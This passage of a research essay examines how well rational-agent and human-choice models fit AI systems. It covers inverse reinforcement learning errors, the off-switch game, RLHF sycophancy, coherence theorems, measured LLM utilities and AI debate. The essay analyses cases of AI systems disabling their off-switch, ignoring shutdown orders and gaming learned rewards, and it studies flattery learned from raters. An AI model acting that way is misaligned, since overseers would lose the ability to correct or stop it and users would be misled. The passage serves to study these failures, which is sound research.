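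They conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which no observation of behaviour can supply. The task isn't hopeless, because people constantly work out what others want and often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. But since the assumptions don't describe behaviour, more data about behaviour can't correct this part of the theory behind the methods.

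Noisy rationality treats every departure from the best choice as random, but people's mistakes are often systematic. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that assuming noisy rationality greatly harmed inference, for example when the simulated person was short-sighted. They also found that a designer often needs to know only the type of bias a person has, because inferences that got its strength wrong were still much better than those that assumed noisy rationality.

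### Which errors a method can survive

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the common models tolerate. The theory that people always choose the best option tolerates none. Noisy rationality does better:

| Error in the model | Does the method still find the best course of action? | Does it still rank all courses of action correctly? |
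|---|---|---|
| Wrong value of $\beta$ | Yes | Yes |
| Mistakes follow some other pattern, but the best action is always the likeliest | Yes | Not in general |
| Wrong discount on later rewards | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Wrong account of what actions lead to | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A chess player who often blunders can still reveal what he is trying to do if his most likely move in each position is the best one. But if a man gives in to temptation and eats cake on most evenings, a method that assumes noisy rationality will wrongly conclude that he prefers cake to health.

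Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that if the discount and the account of the world were nearly right, the inferred reward function would be nearly right too. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that an arbitrarily small error in either can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

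For example, suppose a reward function gives 99 points for entering a park and deducts 100 points for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the deduction counts as 99 points on entry, so the two cancel out and don't affect behaviour. An algorithm that assumes this discount factor fits the data equally well with or without them, and might return either reward function. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.98, the deduction counts as only 98 points, and each visit adds a net point. If both numbers were a thousand times larger, each visit would add 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

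These theorems concern guarantees, so they don't show that large errors are common. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an algorithm might avoid the problem by considering only some reward functions, as long as they include the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, considered actions that vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel. A model of a driver can be wrong about how likely she is to choose a few exact angles and still be nearly right about her behaviour overall. But if those are exactly the angles in the data, the inferred reward function can be badly wrong. They think this is unlikely in practice, because somebody would have to tailor the person's biases to the data.

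They then proved that the error stays in proportion under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising some reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must never make the action more likely again. Let $\theta^*$ be the true numbers in the reward function and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

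where $D$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour, on average over the situations she gets into, and $c$ measures how sharply the choices depend on the reward. If $D$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Halving $D$ halves the bound on the squared error.

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a model of human behaviour affect what an algorithm infers from that behaviour. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so the algorithm inferred the wrong position when its model assumed near-perfect play. As the researchers made the model more like the real players,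 the inferred position became more accurate, and they found no sign that a small error in the model could cause a disastrous error in the inferred position.

The game had only one unknown number, though, and the researchers knew what it meant. They also give an example showing that log-concavity can fail in quite simple problems. Skalse and Abate object to the researchers' measure of error. A reward of 0.01 for some outcome is numerically very close to −0.01, but a system maximising the first will seek the outcome and one maximising the second will avoid it.

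David Manheim asks that people who use a false theory know how much accuracy they are losing, and Hong and colleagues' bound is one way to know this. To calculate the bound, however, designers would have to know how much their model differs from the way people really behave. They can measure this in a computer game, but it would be much harder to measure for the choices that matter most to people, because those choices are rare and their results may take years to appear.

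### Means mistaken for ends

A model of choice can also fail because people are more far-sighted than it assumes. Suppose a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. An AI assistant that can't tell which may cook her vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that common methods of learning from comparisons fail to distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they choose as a means to something else.

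These methods show raters short clips of behaviour and assume that raters judge each clip by adding up the rewards within it. But a rater who sees a robot reach for a key will also think of the door that the key opens. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip lasts one step and raters take the future into account, the method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

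A three-state example shows how much damage such an error can do. Suppose a researcher waits for a call for grant proposals, which comes on one day in a hundred. She then spends a day on forms, which is worth −1, and the next day gets a grant worth 20. The cycle takes 102 days on average and yields 19 points, or about 0.19 a day. Now suppose raters know that forms lead to grants, so the reward model gives a day of forms +1 instead of −1. By this measure, an assistant that applies for every grant earns 21 points per cycle, or about 0.21 a day. One that fills in forms forever without submitting them earns 1 a day, although its work is really worth −1 a day, the worst possible result.

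Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even a slight mixture of means and ends leads to this outcome if the final reward is large and rare enough. They haven't proved it for more realistic settings, but they point to a similar case in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also describe a system whose operators want it to shut down. If it gets reward for steps towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep taking them.

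The raters in these cases are not making mistakes, so better judgement wouldn't help. Designers would need a model that accounts for people's expectations. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example a small error is enough to cause misalignment.

### The off-switch game

Utility indifference tries to remove a system's reason to resist shutdown, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes giving a robot a reason to allow it. The robot aims to do what is best for a particular woman but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

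Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, and she knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to her and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the woman is perfectly rational, a robot never gains by disabling its switch, and loses if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

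Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. She then allows a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so deferring is worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times 10 + 0.2e\times(-10) = 8-10e$$

This falls to 6 when $e$ is 0.2. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by acting without her permission. Sometimes a robot should do so, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

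The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action being good and the stakes are the same, it will defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. A robot that is confident about what people want, rightly or wrongly, will therefore defer to hardly anyone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of fallible people, that the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. Designers could make the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful.

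The robot also has to estimate $e$, and it acts on the estimate. Suppose the woman really errs 5 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth 7.5. A robot that puts her error rate at 30 per cent will calculate that deferring is worth 5 and disable the switch. If it instead underestimates her error rate, and defers to a woman who errs 30 per cent of the time, it loses a point on average, but she keeps control.

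Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person as noisily rational, which implies that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under this model, someone who errs 20 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about 6 per cent of the time when they are 20. But a person who panics in emergencies makes more mistakes as the stakes rise. If a robot relies on this model to interpret her instructions, it will expect her to be more reliable in an emergency and will misread her when her instructions matter most.

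Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, objects that the robot's deference depends on its having an entirely correct model of the human, including what she could value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game. Its main example is a programming error. A robot can choose between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the human knows which. But in one robot in ten, somebody has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain what the human values, but it prefers the risky option either way, so nothing she says can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. In 5 per cent of all cases she therefore loses 50 points, an average loss of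 2.5 across all cases, which is more than she could gain in the rest.

In another of Carey's examples, the robot's model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, so the robot predicts her choices perfectly and passes a test of its model's accuracy. Once the robot is in charge, it always takes the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore every instruction to shut down.

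Carey prefers a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system, with code simple enough for people to verify. In his main example, a robot with such a module is worth 0.9 points on average, because the human can order the safe option and then shut down any robot that disobeys. But a faulty robot might avoid situations where the module works, and Carey leaves that problem open.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that small changes to the game, such as repeating it or making human feedback costly, can also stop the robot from deferring. A commenter on the post replies to Carey that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This is true, but deference that relies on the robot's model of human values, as Thorstad's answer to the shutdown problem does, is least reliable when people most need it.

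Later designs are meant to rely less on that model. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a CIRL robot obeys requests to shut down, including that the human never makes such a request unnecessarily. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a separate goal and ranks it above the robot's task, so the robot can obey the human without first working out whether she is right. The proofs still require the robot to follow the order of priority its designers gave these goals.

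### What success with human comparisons shows

Training on human comparisons has worked well even though the Bradley-Terry model is false. Developers have used this training to turn raw language models into helpful assistants. In 2022, OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a model trained on demonstrations and comparisons to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had no such training.

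The method can tolerate a lot of error in the theory. If raters agree and the better of two answers wins more than half the time, the scores can put the answers in the right order even if the exact probabilities are wrong. Developers also limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point, which makes it harder for the model to find strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. They then try out the result and correct what they don't like. Used this way, the theory is largely a guide, and confidence in the assistant comes from people's experience with it.

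But the success is weaker evidence that the reward model has captured what people want. OpenAI measured success by asking raters which answers they preferred, so a quality that misled raters during training could mislead them again in the evaluation. Success on ordinary questions also supports the claim that raters choose "as if" they were scoring answers, but only for ordinary questions. In the same way, a billiard player's shots on ordinary tables support Friedman's "as if" claim only for ordinary tables. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model can go wrong on other questions. If the better answers in the data tend to be detailed and polite, the model may come to favour detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a reward that looked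 predictive in training leads to answers that people accept less often.

### Where flattery comes from

The best-studied failure of this kind is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

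Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ according to

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is now the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 20 per cent of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score about 0.41 higher, since $e^{0.41}$ is about 60/40, or 1.5. Each unit of $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5:

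| Training strength $\beta$ | Probability that the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

In this example the Bradley-Terry model predicts the raters' choices perfectly. The false assumption is that the more often raters choose an answer, the better it is. A more accurate account of how raters choose would not remove the flattery unless it also distinguished their good reasons from their bad ones. Shapira and colleagues trace the flattery to the raters' preferences, which training amplifies but doesn't create.

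Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how strong the bias is in real data. They used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The middle columns of this table show how often the answer that raters preferred was the more or the less agreeable one. The last column gives the difference between those two figures, in percentage points, for false moral or interpersonal claims only:

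| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference for false moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, and Community Alignment shows that raters don't always reward it elsewhere. So it is too simple to say that people like flattery and models learn it from them. But even a weak preference can do harm. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60 per cent in the example above. The more agreeable answer may have deserved most of those wins, but as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a model trained on many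 valid claims could still learn that agreement in general earns reward.

Some flattery does not come from a model of human choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an automated judge in place of human raters. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when they told the judge to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they told the judge to play those values down. Across 14 already trained models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

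Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for agreeing with a user's false belief by just enough that training doesn't make such agreement more common. To do this, developers have to identify which beliefs are false and decide that agreeing with them is bad even when raters like it. That decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and developers can't derive it from raters' comparisons.

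## Whether more capable AI systems fit the theory of rational agents better

Developers constantly redesign AI systems to choose better, whereas nobody can redesign people to choose more rationally. If choosing better means choosing more like an ideal agent, the theory of rational agents will describe AI systems more accurately as they improve. In a discussion of MIRI's work on decision theory, a commenter called gsastry suggested this as one source of the researchers' intuitions, and a comparison between an idealised reasoner and a Carnot engine as another.

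In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot described an ideal heat engine that no real engine can outperform. If an engine takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and gives off waste heat at temperature $T_c$, it can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

With steam at 840 kelvin (about 570 °C) and cooling water at 300 kelvin, the Carnot limit on efficiency is about 64 per cent. The earliest steam engines reached about 1 per cent, and good modern power stations reach more than 40. Nobody has built a Carnot engine, but engineers learned from the idea which changes would help, such as using hotter steam, and it describes today's engines better than it described the first ones.

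The comparison holds only if there is an ideal for capable systems to approach and something pushes them towards it. Ngo, who questions the idea of perfect rationality, doubts that there is such an ideal. Even engine builders don't aim only for efficiency, because a Carnot engine would have to run infinitely slowly and so would deliver no power. In a simple model, the engine that delivers the most power at those temperatures is only about 40 per cent efficient. A machine with limited time to think may likewise do best by reasoning less than ideally.

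### Money pumps and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The usual argument that more capable systems will come closer to the rational ideal is the money pump. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for any swap he likes. If he starts with juice, he will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to get tea, and a third to get juice again. He wanted every trade, but he is back where he began and three pence poorer. After a hundred rounds he has lost £3. A capable agent would presumably not let this happen, so its preferences should not be circular.

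To get from there to expected utility, people often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries and assumes four axioms, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses to test language models:

| Axiom | What it requires of the agent | Does breaking it lead to a sure loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, it prefers one or values them equally | Only if the agent forgets what it has turned down |
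| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | It can, as with the drinks |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other one is worse | Nobody has shown that it does |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same | It can, but the most careful argument assumes Completeness |

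The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities come from the agent's preferences. Suppose a woman would most like a week's holiday, then a day off, then an extra shift. We can give the holiday a utility of 1 and the shift a utility of 0. If she likes the day off exactly as much as a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the holiday and a 0.3 chance of the shift, the day off has a utility of 0.7.

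### Whether capable agents must satisfy the axioms

The theorem doesn't involve money pumps or losses of any kind. Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, pointed out that AI safety researchers had spent about fifteen years wrongly citing theorems like this one as proof that an agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to do worse by its own standards than it could have done. Thornley found no theorem that proves it. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

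Someone could try to fill the gap in the argument with a money pump for Completeness. The man has a preferential gap between medicine and music, which an extra £100 a year doesn't close. He gives up a job as a doctor at £50,100 to become a musician, then gives up music for a job as a doctor at £50,000. Neither swap goes against his preferences, but he ends up with a worse version of the job he started with.

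Thornley replies that the man can protect himself by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. This rule forbids the second swap, and following it doesn't go against his preferences, because he doesn't prefer medicine at £50,000 to music. Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

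One commenter's supposedly easy way to complete the missing theorem works only on an agent that doesn't follow the rule. It has a trader swap options the agent has no preference between, in whichever direction keeps the money pump going. Another commenter made the better point that an agent which follows the rule will eventually look as if its preferences were complete. Once the man has turned down medicine at £50,100, he will refuse it at £50,000 every time, just as someone who preferred music would. An observer who met him late in his career could therefore fit a utility function to his choices. However, the function would depend on which offers he happened to get first, so nobody could have worked it out in advance from his preferences.

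A third commenter thought that Thornley had attacked a weak version of the argument and that whole theories of coherent behaviour matter more than any single theorem. That is a reason to use expected utility theory as a guide, but it isn't evidence that trained systems will conform to it.

The philosopher Adam Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, but he doubts that this will make them immune to every money pump. To run one, somebody has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. A swindler has easier methods, such as lying, which work on perfect maximisers too. Organisations can also succeed with circular preferences. If three directors rank three plans ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, yet companies still decide by majority vote. Consistency also takes computing power that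 a system could use for something else.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that maximising utility would take too much computation, because the things that make an outcome good or bad interact, and no physical computer could evaluate all the combinations. Even 24 yes-or-no features yield nearly 17 million combinations. This is a good argument against exact maximisation, but a system could still approximate maximisation more and more closely. Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation may push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations where someone is likely to exploit them.

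He also points out that even if every AI system maximised expected utility, we could not predict anything from that alone. The man who keeps paying for drinks might simply like coffee at ten, tea at eleven and juice at noon. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. We can use the theory to make predictions only after restricting what the utility function can be about, which requires knowledge of the particular system. Thorstad and Gallow reached much the same conclusion about power-seeking.

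### Two readings of "utility"

What it means for a system to fit the theory also depends on what "utility" refers to. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List distinguish mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of an agent, from behaviourism, the view that talk of preferences and beliefs only redescribes the agent's behaviour. They defend mentalism in economics and compare preferences to electrons, so the disagreement between the two views is a smaller version of the dispute over scientific realism. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers the mentalist reading when the theory is used to describe how agents choose, but thinks the behaviourist reading is indispensable when it is used to say how they should choose.

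On the behaviourist reading, a system fits the theory if its choices form the right pattern, whatever produces them. A program that looks up every choice in an enormous table could fit perfectly. On the mentalist reading, something inside the system has to represent how good each outcome is, and changing that representation has to change the system's choices. The lookup table fails this test, but a program that calculates utilities and often makes planning mistakes might pass it, even though its choices look inconsistent.

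The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. A utility function that describes something driving a system's choices may well keep predicting them there, but we have little reason to expect this of a function that only summarises past choices. A safety method that uses expected utility theory as a premise therefore needs more than a good summary of past choices, unless people have tested the system in every kind of situation that matters.

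### Predicting arbitrary agents

In a comment on riceissa's post, Wentworth wrote that he expects the problem of analysing arbitrary agents to be directly solvable. He thinks this alone makes agent foundations by far the most important kind of AI safety research, though he thinks other reasons may also suffice.

Kosoy objected, on the basis of Rice's theorem, that analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. For any computer program, someone could write an agent that runs it in the background and disobeys its operators only if the program finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether such an agent would disobey could also determine whether any given program will finish, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that. Kosoy said a theory of this kind would need at least some constraints on how people design the agent.

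Competence may be a useful constraint. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is capable enough, one can recover a model of its surroundings from its choices alone, however people built it. They assume that the agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ steps, and that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They don't assume that it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in.

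The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. A robot has to push it 100 times, and it can aim either for the door to open at most $r$ times or for it to open more than $r$ times. Its first move shows which goal it has picked. When $r$ is small, a capable robot aims for more than $r$, and when $r$ reaches about 30 it switches. From the switching point, an observer can work out that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. In general, if $p$ is the true probability of some change and $\hat p$ is the probability recovered from the agent's choices,

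$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $p$ is 0.3 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.09 when the agent can pursue goals with 101 steps. The error is at most about 0.009 when it can pursue goals with 10,001 steps.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow for. They also proved that an agent which pursues only immediate results needs no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

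This is much like what Wentworth wants, but expected utility combines probabilities with utilities, and the theorem covers only the probabilities. It shows that a capable agent's behaviour must reflect roughly correct probabilities, which must become more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. It can't show that the agent has utilities of its own, because the researchers give the agent its goals. It also proves only that the agent's policy contains a model of the world, not that the agent plans with that model.

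Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract such models to check whether an agent's plans are safe, as proposals like Guaranteed Safe AI require. If the method can be made to work in environments with vastly more than 20 states, it would answer the complaint that nobody can write an accurate enough world model by hand.

### The preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the other half, utilities, in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Then they gave every outcome an average utility and a variance, chosen so that this formula fitted the model's choices as well as possible:

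$$P=\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model chooses the first of two outcomes, $d$ is the first outcome's average utility minus the second's, and $s$ is the square root of the sum of their variances. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time.

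The formula predicted the choices of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of such sets, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1 per cent. The theory requires the utility of a gamble to equal the expected utility of its possible results, and the larger models came closer to this. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

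Most of this evidence concerns utility as a summary of choices. To look for utilities inside the network, Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear formulas, to estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The information is therefore present in these networks, but probing can't establish that the networks use it to choose. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed to match.

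Newer models also have consistent rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held out for testing. But it also reports that the outcomes the models prefer fail to act as incentives for their behaviour. This is a serious problem for predicting what a system will do from its stated preferences.

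The way researchers ask about preferences can also affect the results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and a perfect 1.000, with OpenAI's frontier models scoring highest. It also reports that some models favour an option because of its position when the options are nearly identical. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.000 on a test of whether it treats identical options alike. Mazeika and colleagues deal with this bias by combining the answers from both orders, so a model that always picks the first option is recorded as choosing each option half the time. It then looks indifferent, even though it may not have compared the outcomes.

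A stricter test measures how strong preferences are. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. If its choices come from one set of utilities with the same kind of random noise added to each, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model it tested broke this rule too often for any single ranking with such noise to explain. Mazeika and colleagues used a more flexible formula, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. If C's utility varies much more than the other two, the model may choose A over C only slightly more than 70 per cent of the time. This flexibility makes a good fit easier to get, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the model has a single set of values.

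Moral choices fit a single ranking less well. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) reported testing five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each, varying the severity of the situations and the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 cases, and no model's choices were transitive in all 12 sets.

Models are also inconsistent when they put numbers on preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a particular person would pay for things. If she would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, she should pay £10 to exchange the second for the first, but the models' estimates weren't consistent in this way. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.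 But an assistant that fits a utility function to such estimates and acts on it is relying on a false theory of its own judgements.

The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the order of preferences from their strength. A ranking needs only the right order to avoid circles and predict most choices. Expected utility theory also needs the strengths, because an agent has to weigh a small chance of something very good against a large chance of something fairly good. Larger models clearly come closer to having a consistent order. The evidence that the strengths of their preferences are consistent is weaker and comes mainly from the tests with gambles.

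### Goals and errors

A system could have consistent preferences and do little to satisfy them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. It tests a model on the parts of a task, estimates from the results how well the model should be able to do the whole task, and compares this estimate with the model's actual performance. Most models fell short of the estimate. For instance, a model that can average several measurements may take only one.

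Without such a comparison, a model that lacks an ability looks the same as one that doesn't pursue the goal. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) begins with tests of ability, then changes the environment and the goals, and also probes what the model represents internally.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes that models make become more consistent as the models improve. They had each model answer the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

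$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 1.

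The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, all far behind the best models of late 2026. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of this, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the matter. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were about as accurate but much less consistent.

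Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the share of a system's error that is random doesn't measure how large the error is. A superhuman system that almost never erred would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also noted that larger Gemma 3 models from Google had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on four of five groups of questions. One of the study's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency between attempts, and agreed that some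 of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

The measure also can't show whether a model maximises expected utility. A model that always gives the same wrong answer may not be pursuing anything, and a noisily rational agent with a perfectly stable goal can make errors that are all variance. In an experiment that bears more directly on the question, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their total error fell, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

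If larger systems develop in the same way, the theory of rational agents will describe their average behaviour increasingly well, and most of its errors will be noise. Averaging easily removes noise from answers to questions. When Hägele and colleagues averaged 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell to roughly a thirty-second of its original level. But an agent usually can't average over repeated attempts at an action such as deleting a file or sending a payment, because it can't undo the first attempt.

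## AI debate as a method drawn from complexity theory

Training on human comparisons rewards answers that convince people, and raters are easier to mislead when they can't check an answer themselves. Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides who won. The theory behind debate comes from computational complexity theory, which also underlies cryptography, the field Kosoy uses as a model for a theory of alignment.

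### The 2018 argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems against each other. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of passports, because each debater gains by raising whatever the other left out. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

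The mathematical argument uses three classes of problem. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play is in PSPACE. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

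Now let the judge be a polynomial-time program $H$. If one system proposes an answer and $H$ checks it, they can settle questions in NP. Letting a second system reply makes harder questions possible, and further turns extend the range again. The first debater can win on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)=1$$

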